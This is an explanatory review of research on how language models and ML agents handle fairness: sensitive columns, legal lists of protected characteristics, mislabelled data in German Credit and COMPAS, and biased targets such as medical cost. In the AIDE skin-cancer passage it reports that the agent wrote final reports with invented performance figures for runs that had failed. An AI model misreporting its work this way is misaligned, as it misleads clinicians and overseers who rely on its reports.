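Bui and colleagues treat fairness through unawareness as a basic principle that these models have failed to learn. A reviewer can check whether code follows this principle by reading it, before anyone has trained a model and without choosing a measure of fairness. The principle also prevents a system from treating otherwise identical applicants differently because one is a woman, which the American credit statute forbids.

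But a model is not necessarily unfair if it uses a sensitive attribute, or fair if it doesn't. Apart from the problem of proxies, leaving out group membership may cause systematic errors about one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women in a table of defendants each have two earlier convictions, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are arrested again. A model that uses only the convictions gives all of them a risk of 40%, which is ten points too high for the women. If sex is also an input, the model can give the women 30% and the men 50%.

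The second model is more accurate for both groups, but it gives a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. Someone who cares most about equal treatment of individuals will reject it, while someone who cares most about accurate scores for each group will prefer it. Counting how often the sex column appears cannot show which model is fairer, because that depends on which of these concerns matters more.

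Bui and colleagues accept that whether a model with sensitive inputs makes biased predictions depends on the data. But they argue that including a sensitive attribute creates the potential for discrimination and requires an explicit justification. A fairness method that needs the sensitive column during training, such as the reweighing in FairAgent, could provide one. The researchers looked for justifications by hand in 180 pipelines, half of them written under the ban with step-by-step thinking. All 180 used the sensitive columns as ordinary inputs, with no fairness method.

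The hand check is convincing evidence that these models were not including race in order to correct for it. A program that puts race into a credit model without notice deserves a warning, particularly if the user won't read the code. These points justify treating the 88% as a measure of risk, but they don't justify the paper's statement that bias is more prevalent in pipelines than in rules, because the two figures describe different things. A rule that subtracts a point for being female affects women by design, whereas a random forest that receives sex as one of 12 inputs may barely use it. Comparing the predictions of pipelines trained with and without the sensitive columns would have shown how much including them mattered.

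In all seven tables, the correct answer according to the reference list is to leave out the sensitive columns, so a language model that deleted race, sex, age and place from every table would get a perfect score. It would also delete sex from a hospital's heart-failure model, where physicians may need it. Even for lending, the reference list is stricter than the American statute, which allows some uses of age. A test of judgement would need some tables where the sensitive column belongs in the model.

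### Two agents and a skin-tone column

Richter and colleagues studied skin cancer detection in a setting where the user names the sensitive attribute and the system trains and runs its own pipeline. They tested AIDE (with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini) and Amazon's MLZero (with GPT-4.1), two agents that write, run and improve machine-learning programs on their own. These models are all well behind the current ones.

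The agents received Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of over 17,000 skin images with a column for skin tone, and had to build a program that separates malignant from benign lesions. The researchers renamed and shuffled the columns to make it harder for the agents to rely on memorised solutions. They then tested the programs on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin.

They wrote four versions of the request. The first came from an imaginary dermatologist and did not mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third asked for the smallest possible difference in performance between light and dark skin, without sacrificing overall performance. The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training. Each agent ran seven times on each request, for 56 runs.

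The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fairness measure was the difference between the skin-tone groups with the highest and lowest AUC:

AUC gap = max(AUC_g) − min(AUC_g), taken over the skin-tone groups g.

The researchers compared the agents' pipelines with three pipelines written by experts and with the decisions of three dermatologists on the same images. Both agents did worse than the expert pipelines on performance and fairness, and their results varied much more between runs. All of the agents' pipelines scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists in AUC, on a scale of 100. The paper plots the AUC values and gaps but doesn't list the exact numbers. More detailed requests did not make the results fairer.

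The requests did change what the agents wrote:

| Request | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | Never reads the skin-tone column | About half of the pipelines use skin tone as an input |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | Never reads the skin-tone column | Skin tone as an input, plus weights unrelated to skin tone |
| Smallest possible gap | 3 of 7 measure the gap and try to reduce it | Similar, with 2 pipelines reporting AUC by group |
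| Suggested methods | 7 of 7 measure the gap and try to reduce it | 2 of 7 give skin-tone groups different weights |

AIDE's response to the second request is an example of fairness through unawareness, intentionally or not. Its pipelines did not use the skin-tone column, so they could not measure whether they worked equally well on dark skin. Leaving out the column could not hide skin tone from the model, because the images show it.

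The expert pipelines used the skin-tone labels differently. During training, they compared saved versions of the model and chose one that balanced overall AUC against the gap between skin tones. The model took only the image as input, so a score that only records whether the attribute is an input would miss this use. One of these pipelines, trained on cleaned data without duplicates, had a far smaller gap than any of the agents' pipelines. The cleaning may account for part of the difference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the model this way.

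In all seven runs with the fourth request, AIDE identified the right attribute, measured the gap and applied a recognised method, but it still didn't produce a fairer classifier. Richter and colleagues looked at the intermediate results and found that AUC for the darkest skin was often close to that of random guessing. Giving those images more weight could not help much if the model had learned almost nothing useful from them.

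The study is small, with one medical task and seven runs per request, and its authors call the results preliminary. They compared whole systems, so the results could be due as much to a weak search procedure as to the language model. Researchers mostly measure the progress of such agents with MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions that usually give each entry a single performance score. One of the competitions is on melanoma, and its data has no skin-tone labels, so an agent could score well on it while failing on dark skin.

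A software fault in AIDE prevented many of its scripts from running when the agent launched them, and some runs ended without a working pipeline. AIDE still wrote final reports for those runs, with invented performance figures. A dermatologist who read only such a report would have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. The researchers repaired the fault before the main experiment.

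## NLPGuard and the UK Equality Act: whose list of protected characteristics a model applies

Bui and colleagues banned "sensitive attributes" without naming any, so what counted as sensitive depended on the model. A developer can avoid this by putting a legal list in the prompt. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did so with GPT-3.5 and the UK Equality Act 2010. The Act protects nine characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity.

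NLPGuard works on text rather than tables. It starts from a trained text classifier, such as one that detects toxic comments and has learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. It then uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the words that refer to protected characteristics. Judging a single word is similar to judging a column name without a description, so the results are relevant to tables too.

### Sorting words into nine categories

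NLPGuard ranks words by how much each contributes to the classifier's predictions. GPT-3.5 then labels the most influential ones. The system removes the flagged words, or whole sentences containing them, from the training data, and the developer retrains the classifier.

The prompt defines each characteristic and links to official guidance, which GPT-3.5 presumably could not open. For each word, the model must return one characteristic or "None", a reliability score from 0 to 100, and an explanation. It assigned "homosexual" to sexual orientation with a score of 100 and "headscarf" to religion and belief with a score of 90. Its explanation for "headscarf" was that people commonly associate the garment with religion, particularly Islam, where women wear it as a symbol of modesty.

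"Headscarf" doesn't name a religion, so GPT-3.5 identified it as a proxy by association. Greco and colleagues also tried a fixed dictionary of 51 terms from earlier research. It matched only nine of the toxicity classifier's 400 most influential words, while GPT-3.5 flagged 93.

The example also shows a weakness of the answer format, which allows only one characteristic per word. GPT-3.5's explanation mentions that women wear the headscarf, which connects it with sex as well, but a developer who removed only the words labelled as sex-related would leave it in. A headscarf can also be a fashion item or cover hair loss after chemotherapy, but GPT-3.5 saw only the word. When the researchers repeated the labelling with up to ten example sentences per word, the new labels overlapped with the old ones by 75%.

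A score of 90 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Greco and colleagues do not report whether GPT-3.5 was correct more often on words with higher scores.

### How the labels compared with people's

Two members of the research team read the Equality Act and labelled the 400 words independently. The researchers also recruited crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, and kept the answers of 246 reliable ones, with about five answers per word. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

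kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of words on which two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Labeller | Words flagged | Kappa with expert 1 | Kappa with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 72 | – | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 66 | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
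| Crowdworkers | 108 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The paper doesn't give precision and recall, but these figures imply them, assuming that kappa compares only "protected" with "not protected" and that the paper lists the scores in the order of the experts. On those assumptions, GPT-3.5 and expert 1 flagged 61 of the same words. Measured against expert 1, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 85% and a precision of 66%, while expert 2 had a recall of 81% and a precision of 88%. GPT-3.5 found about as many of expert 1's words as expert 2, who had read the Act, but it also flagged 32 words that expert 1 did not, compared with eight for expert 2. Measured against expert 2, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 77% and a precision of 55%.

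Greco and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 outperformed the crowdworkers. It agreed better with the experts, but it also had better instructions. The question given to the crowdworkers, as printed, lists the UK Equality Act's nine protected characteristics without defining them, even though most of the crowdworkers were in the United States.

The scores also don't measure whether GPT-3.5 put a word in the right category. If it had put "headscarf" under disability, it would still have counted as agreeing with an expert who chose religion.

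GPT-3.5 also helped to measure the system's success. After the researchers removed the sentences with flagged words and retrained the classifier, GPT-3.5 identified 37 protected words among the 400 most influential, down from 93. Both counts omit any kind of protected word that GPT-3.5 doesn't recognise.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models can probably apply the nine definitions at least as well. But the experiment does not show which characteristics a model would look for if the prompt listed none.

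### Columns that could reveal a model's own list

Age and sex cannot reveal which list a model uses by default, because both the British and the American credit lists include them. Columns on which the laws differ would be more useful:

| Column | Equality Act, as defined in the prompt | US credit statute | GDPR Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Named | Not named | Not named; health data is |
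| Citizenship | Named, under race | Not named; national origin is | Not named; racial or ethnic origin is |
| Income from public assistance | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Trade union membership | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Caste | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Researchers could give a model a loan table with these five columns and ask which ones raise fairness concerns, without supplying a definition. If it flagged pregnancy and citizenship but not public assistance, its answer would resemble the British list. If it flagged all five, it would be applying a broader definition than any of the three laws. Researchers could then repeat the question for lenders in Manchester, Ohio and Mumbai to see whether the model adapts its answer to the location.

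Caste would be an informative case. An Indian table may have a column called "category" with the values SC, ST and OBC, the official abbreviations for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. A model would have to recognise the codes, then decide which protected characteristic, if any, covers them. With NLPGuard's definitions, it could put caste under race, as a form of ethnic origin, or answer "None". Indigenous status fits more easily under ethnic origin.

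The definition of a listed characteristic can be narrower than the word's usual meaning. The prompt defines disability as a physical or mental impairment with a "substantial and long-term adverse effect" on normal daily activities. A model that follows this definition closely would not flag a column that records temporary injuries. A column for days of sick leave would be harder to judge, because it covers both brief illnesses and lasting conditions.

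### Which attributes researchers study

None of the column tests discussed so far gives a separate score for caste, indigenous status or disability. Migration status is covered slightly better, because Bui and colleagues' study included data on people born abroad.

The wider literature also concentrates on a few attributes. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) surveys 164 papers published up to early 2022. It reports that age, gender and race account for about 72.5% of the works, or 79.5% with country included, though a summary box gives 79.5% for age, gender and race alone. Its table of attributes lists gender for 24 papers, race for 21, age for 15, country for six, religion for two and marital status for one. The table has no entry for disability, caste, indigenous status or migration status, although country and ethnicity overlap with migration status. The counts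 appear to cover only papers from software-engineering venues.

The researchers attribute this pattern to the datasets, because age, gender and race are common columns in the popular tables and easy to change in an experiment. In their survey, 19 publications used Adult and 17 used German Credit. They also excluded papers not in English, so the survey would have missed, for example, work on caste published in Hindi.

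A language model's training text is much broader than this literature. It presumably includes history, journalism and court cases about caste and disability, so the model may have learned a great deal about both. Examples of people marking a caste or disability column as sensitive in a dataset are probably rarer. Many papers and programs treat sex as the protected attribute in Adult, but far fewer treat a disability column that way in any dataset. This could make a model less likely to connect what it has learned about disability with a column name, but we can't tell from the survey whether it does.

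### When the rules change after training

A model can also learn a rule that later changes. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed American lending law by removing the effects test from Regulation B. It proposed the change on November 13, 2025, and issued the final rule on April 22, 2026, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). According to the bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also states that the credit statute does not recognise liability for "disparate impact", meaning harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral.

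Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) says the regulator has taken this position for the first time in nearly 50 years. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed. Cooley notes that the rule followed other moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

A model whose training text ended before November 2025 would presumably answer that a neutral lending policy can break federal credit rules through its effects alone. One whose text ended a few months later might describe the removal of this effects test as a proposal. Even if the training text continued past the date the removal took effect, it would contain decades of writing about the test and only months of writing about its removal. All of these models could still correctly name age and sex as sensitive,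 but they would be more likely to make mistakes when explaining why a proxy such as "job" matters.

The new rule also changed how lenders may use a listed column. Special purpose credit programs offer loans to groups that have had difficulty getting credit. The rule prohibits lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. A model whose knowledge predates the rule might describe a race column in such a program's data as a permitted remedy.

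A separate rule of May 1, 2026 removed LGBTQIA+-owned business status and the detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. If lenders stop recording these details, a model given only the schema will have no column to flag.

Supplying the rules in the prompt helps only if the text is current. After both rules had come out, the bureau's page on Regulation B still gave August 2, 2024 as the date of the latest amendment and said that an updated version would follow. A notice at the top of the page described the changes, but a tool that copied only the numbered provisions would have missed it and could have given the model the old text.

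The new position is not settled law either. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the National Urban League's lawsuit is the second against the rule.

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law bars. Under the rule, a mortgage lender in New Jersey may have to examine a proxy that the federal regulator no longer treats as a source of liability under the credit statute. A model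 can't give that lender a reliable answer without knowing the state and the date.

### Matching average opinion

Without a legal list, a model might use something close to average opinion. A study of privacy gives some evidence, although it used written texts and did not ask about fairness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 13 language models and 677 people from 45 countries to rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts came from blogs, emails, reviews, medical questions and online forums. Each person rated 20 texts, which gave each text about 55 human ratings.

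The participants often disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was only 0.39. The models agreed very strongly with the average human rating of each text but much less with individual participants.

Part of this difference arises because averaging 55 ratings cancels out many individual quirks, so a sensible person would also agree better with the average than with another person. Comparing each participant with the average of the others would show whether the models represent general opinion better than a typical person does, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

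Meisenbacher and colleagues found that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, but their averages suggest that this applies mainly to small models. People's ratings averaged 2.4, while Llama 3.2 1B's averaged 3.6. The seven proprietary models averaged about 2.3, including GPT-4o at 2.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.1. All of these models have since been superseded.

The study is only a weak test of whether models favour Western views, because the average ratings from different continents were all between 2.2 and 2.4. The gaps were larger on some kinds of text. For posts on a mental health forum, North Americans averaged 3.5, Africans 3.0 and GPT-4o 3.4. GPT-4o was closer to the North Americans, but this comparison covers only 25 texts, and two other models rated the same posts above 4.

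An average can also hide a small group's opinion almost completely. The eight non-binary participants gave the texts an average of 2.9, and 4.0 for the mental health posts, compared with 3.2 for all participants. Eight people are too few to represent non-binary people in general. They also supplied only about one in 85 of the ratings, so a model could match the overall average almost perfectly whether or not its ratings resembled theirs. Judging a model's choice of sensitive columns by majority opinion would create the same problem, because many protected groups are minorities.

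### A broad reading or a stated list

Relying on a model's broad reading has clear advantages because legal lists omit some sensitive attributes. Greco and colleagues point to efforts to extend protection to socio-economic status, health status, genetic heritage and physical appearance, none of which is a separate category in the 2010 Act. A model could already flag a column for parents' income, but a reviewer who follows the Act could not do so unless Parliament changed it.

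Unequal outcomes can also persist after a regulator stops treating them as grounds for liability. Rouzer, writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs in the National Urban League's case, reports that in 2023 lenders still rejected mortgage applicants of colour more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. A column with information about race can contribute to such a gap whatever the current rule is.

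A broad reading is riskier when software acts on the flags automatically, as NLPGuard does by deleting words. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that a model may connect words with protected groups because of stereotypes in its training text. They also had GPT-3.5 label about 15,000 words and published a dictionary of the 540 it marked as protected, so any mistakes could spread to other people's systems.

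A stated list gives reviewers a source to check, as the aid organisations' protocols did. It also stays the same when the developer switches to another model, even if the new model applies it somewhat differently. NLPGuard's users can exempt a characteristic that the task requires, or add a new one just by changing the prompt. But the list has to suit the setting, and it is not obvious why British law should determine which words matter in comments on Wikipedia, which has contributors all over the world.

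People in the groups concerned may notice problems that neither a law nor a model would identify. For example, deaf applicants might object to a column called "phone_verified" if the lender verifies people only by voice call. NLPGuard's evaluation did not test for this kind of knowledge. Its two experts were members of the research team and lived in Western countries. The paper reports the crowdworkers' sex, age, education, race and location, but not their religion or whether any had a disability.

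Consulting people about every table would be slow, and members of a group may disagree. It is more practical to consult them once about a type of decision, such as consumer lending, and reuse the list. A tool could then treat the legal list as a minimum, add the concerns from the consultation, and show the model's suggestions separately. For German Credit, it might report "age: named in the credit statute" and "job: not named, suggested by the model because the codes include residency". The reviewer could check the first against the statute and the second against the description of the codes.

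## German Credit and COMPAS: column names and targets that mislead

A model can match column names to protected characteristics when the prompt includes a legal list of them, but the match is only useful if the columns contain what their names suggest. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), fairness researchers use Adult, COMPAS and German Credit more than any other datasets, and both COMPAS and German Credit contain column names that even a careful reader would misunderstand. The target can also mislead, so a developer who flags every sensitive attribute correctly can still train a model to predict the wrong thing.

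### The "sex" column in German Credit

The original German Credit table combines marital status and sex in one column. Its documentation assigns each code in that column to either men or women, so the column looks easy to split in two. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits it this way and reports that all studies of the dataset treat sex as the protected attribute.

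The original documentation of German Credit's codes was wrong, and in 2019 Ulrike Grömping published corrected codes, which are the basis of the South German Credit edition. In the column for personal status and sex, code 2 covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's description of the corrected edition, sex cannot be recovered from this column. The code table also doesn't list widows in any of the female categories.

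A simplified table with a "sex" column therefore almost certainly takes it from the faulty codes. For example, *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women, of whom 109 defaulted (35%), and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted (28%). But if the 310 "women" are the people with code 2, an unknown number of them are single men. The 109 defaults could then come from, say, 47 of 155 women (30%) and 62 of 155 single men (40%), and the table doesn't show the actual split.

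A model that flags "sex" in such a table is still right. The name refers to a protected characteristic, and a lender should normally keep the column out of a credit model even if the entries are unreliable. The unreliable entries become a problem when someone uses the column to measure or correct unfairness. A tool that closes the gap between "men" and "women" in this table would adjust decisions for two mixed groups, and some of the benefit could go to single men. Any check of whether housing is a proxy for sex would have the same flaw.

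The problem doesn't affect some of the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues compared each applicant's results under both values for sex, so the original value didn't matter. Bui and colleagues only examined which columns the code used. But comparisons of how often men and women receive a favourable prediction, and measures of accuracy by sex, depend on the table's entries for sex.

The values would not reveal the mistake, because a column with 690 entries of "male" and 310 of "female" looks normal for bank customers in the 1970s. The same documentation also has the codes for foreign workers reversed, which is easier to spot because it makes fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German. A language model that saw both the codes and the counts might notice that this is implausible.

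The corrected description would help a model more than the rows would. With it, a model could flag the combined column as sensitive and warn that the column can't support an audit by sex. Age is a safer choice for testing fairness methods on this table. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used age instead of sex and found that 73% of borrowers over 25 had good credit outcomes, compared with 58% of younger borrowers.

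### Several possible targets in COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. The published tables contain at least five columns that someone could choose as the target:

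| Column | What it records |
|---|---|
| two_year_recid | A new arrest within two years |
| is_recid | A new arrest at any time before the records end |
| is_violent_recid | A new arrest for a violent offence |
| decile_score | The tool's own score for general reoffending, from 1 to 10 |
| v_decile_score | The tool's own score for violent reoffending, from 1 to 10 |

The fairness toolkit AIF360 uses two_year_recid as the COMPAS target, while another toolkit, Responsibly, uses is_recid. In a version of COMPAS on Hugging Face, the task named "two-years-recidividity" is described as predicting whether the defendant will be a violent recidivist. A language model that relied on this description would misinterpret a column whose name was nearly clear enough by itself.

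The score columns are easy to confuse with outcomes. A model trained to predict decile_score would learn to imitate COMPAS, including any bias in its scores, rather than predict who was arrested. The name "risk" is especially confusing because its role varies between tables. In the German Credit version with a "Risk" column, that column is the target. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 a COMPAS table in which "risk" was an input and "two year recid" was the target.

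Documentation doesn't always resolve the confusion. A data dictionary hosted by the R Project describes decile_score as the decile of the COMPAS score and v_decile_score as the predicted decile of the COMPAS score. The second description omits that v_decile_score concerns violence, the one fact that distinguishes the two columns.

Even two_year_recid, the most precise of the five names, gives no sign of an error in the data. ProPublica's records ended around April 1, 2016, so only people screened by April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica applied this cutoff to people with no new arrest but not to those who had one. The table therefore contains 998 extra people with new arrests. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

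A model trained on the faulty table would tend to overestimate everyone's risk. Barenstein found that the error had little effect on the tool's false positive and false negative rates, which are central to the debate about racial bias in COMPAS. The error matters much more to a court that wants to know how likely a defendant is to be arrested again.

### Rearrest and reoffending

A court deciding whether to release someone wants to know whether that person will commit another crime, but the table records arrests. ProPublica counted a new offence as reoffending if it led to a jail booking, and excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. Someone who commits a burglary and avoids arrest therefore gets the same label as someone who commits no crime, and an innocent person arrested by mistake may get the same label as a burglar.

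If we ignore mistaken arrests, the rearrest rate in a group g is

P(rearrest | g) = P(reoffence | g) × P(rearrest | reoffence, g).

Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and three quarters in the second, where they patrol more. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 30%. A model trained on arrests would give people from the second neighbourhood higher risk scores, although both groups reoffend equally often. An audit that checked those scores against arrests would find them accurate for both neighbourhoods.

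This is an example of label bias, an error in the target that makes some groups' outcomes look better or worse than they are. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that researchers often assume such errors are random noise. When the errors aren't random, a model that predicts the recorded outcome well may still predict the true outcome badly.

Label bias also affects which inputs are useful. In the example, adding the neighbourhood to the model would improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of reoffending. A language model asked to select useful columns could reasonably include the neighbourhood if the target meant arrest and leave it out if it meant reoffending, but the name "two_year_recid" can suggest either. The column for earlier offences has a similar problem, because it also reflects where the police made arrests.

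One response is to predict violent rearrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that recent checks of racial bias in risk tools have mostly used this target because arrests in general may not reflect offending. But violent offenders can also avoid arrest, and their chance of arrest may differ by race, so this target also needs checking. Predicting only violent rearrest also leaves less data to learn from. In ProPublica's main samples, 2,809 of 6,172 defendants had a new arrest of any kind within two years, but only 652 of 4,020 had one for a violent offence.

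Ceccon and colleagues tested how much label bias can matter by changing some favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data of seven datasets, but only for the disadvantaged group. In separate runs, they removed members of that group from the training data. They conclude that label bias is the more serious problem and that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation. They describe their test data as unbiased, but for COMPAS this only means that they had not altered the labels, which still reflected the effects of policing.

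### How the target changes the fairness question

ProPublica compared the tool's general score with all new arrests and its violence score with new arrests for violent crimes. In the table, a false positive is someone the tool scored as medium or high risk who had no new arrest, and a false negative is someone it scored as low risk who had one.

| Outcome | Share with this outcome (Black / white) | False positive rate (Black / white) | False negative rate (Black / white) |
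|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 51% / 39% | 45% / 23% | 28% / 48% |
| New arrest for violence | 14% / 9% | 38% / 18% | 38% / 63% |

The two targets raise a similar complaint about race, because the tool's mistakes are harsher on Black defendants either way. They differ more in how often a warning is correct. Of the people with a medium or high score, 61% had a new arrest, but of those with a medium or high violence score, only 20% had a new arrest for violence. The violence target therefore makes it harder to justify detaining anyone of any race on the basis of the score.

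The direction of the sex disparity in COMPAS depends on which score is the target. ProPublica compared men and women with similar age, race, criminal history and later arrests. Women were 19.4% more likely than men to receive a medium or high score for general reoffending (decile_score). For the violence score (v_decile_score), ProPublica's coefficient for women is −0.729, so their odds of a medium or high score were about half those of similar men (e^−0.729 ≈ 0.48). Two reviewers who both flagged sex as sensitive would therefore disagree about which sex the tool treats more harshly if one picked decile_score and the other picked v_decile_score.

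*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the relevant outcome is whether someone will commit a violent crime. No column in the table records that. A language model asked to choose a target can pick the closest column, but it should also be able to report that the right one is missing.

### Predicting cost in place of medical need

The best-known case of a harmful target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and many use an algorithm to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

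At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

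The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its target was the next year's medical costs, and it predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The bias arose because Black patients had medical costs $1,801 lower per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

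They then trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
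| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still identified many of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

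A tool that only looks for sensitive attributes would have missed the problem. Even if it had flagged race with perfect precision and recall, the developers would have replied that they had already excluded it. The cost column was also accurately named. Someone had to notice that cost is a poor measure of need, and that the gap between the two is related to race. The hospital's race records then made it possible to measure the effect.

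Cost was a defensible target, because one aim of the programme was to save money and cost prediction was standard across the industry. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients are underdiagnosed, even 26.7% may be too low. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score.

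### Tests of target choice by language models

Like FairAgent, *DARE-bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, uses a language model to suggest targets. It has a prompt for reading a dataset's description and listing up to three columns that could work as a target. The cost column in the hospital data meets that criterion.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) is the closest direct test. It covers one way a recorded outcome can differ from the outcome a decision-maker needs. Suppose child-welfare workers want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do not investigate. In past cases, investigations often led to services that reduced the risk. A model trained on all past cases may therefore rate a child as safe because similar children received help.

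If Y is the recorded outcome, X the child's other recorded features and T = 1 means that workers investigated, the workers need the expected value of Y(0), the outcome without an investigation. One solution is to train only on cases without one, using

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

This works if the recorded features account for why workers investigated some children and not others, and if there are enough similar children in both groups.

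Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and job training. Each prompt described the columns and included ten example rows. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. One of the six older models, Claude Opus 4.8, also graded all the code without running it. In a check of the newer models' answers, its main grade matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases.

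The table shows how often the code estimated the outcome without the intervention:

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, with an explanation of how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, with the same explanation | 100% | 99% | 99% |

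The newer models could nearly always solve the problem when the prompt described it in ordinary language, but often did not otherwise. The unguided prompt didn't include the fact that the user wanted the risk without the intervention, so predicting the recorded outcome was a fairly literal reading. Many of the newer models' answers still mentioned the difference. In child welfare, 57% mentioned the problem but left it unsolved in the code, and most of those warned that the predictions did not show the risk without services, so a user who read the explanation would be much better informed than one who only ran the program.

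The high score for job training may partly reflect familiarity with the data. Zhang and Coston note that this data is well known in research on the effects of interventions, and some answers included the names of the source datasets despite changes to the tables. The 2% for health care may be less harmful than it looks, because only about 0.9% of the patient records involve the intervention, and leaving them out would barely change the training data.

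The health-care table was a modified version of the artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, with cost as the outcome. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure of need, but they did not score whether the models' answers identified this problem. A model could pass by predicting what patients would cost without the programme, which still uses cost to measure need, the flaw that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

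No published test appears to measure whether language models detect label bias. Researchers could start with the hospital data by giving a model all three targets from Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, describing the programme's purpose, and asking which target to use and why. They would also need to test an unfamiliar case, such as a school that gives extra tutoring to the pupils who have used the most tutoring before, because a model that flagged only medical costs might be repeating criticism of a famous study from its training data.

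Mistakes here could be hard for users to correct. Zhang and Coston cite a 2026 Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent favoured, which the researchers had chosen at random. People with less training might be even less likely to question a recommended target.

### What a schema reveals about an outcome

Some problems with a target are visible in the schema. The child-welfare table has columns called "screened_in" and "re_referred", and these names alone suggest that an earlier decision may have affected the outcome. A hospital schema with columns for both cost and chronic conditions offers two possible targets. If it has only the cost column, a model can still flag that cost may not measure need, but it would have to recommend collecting other data.

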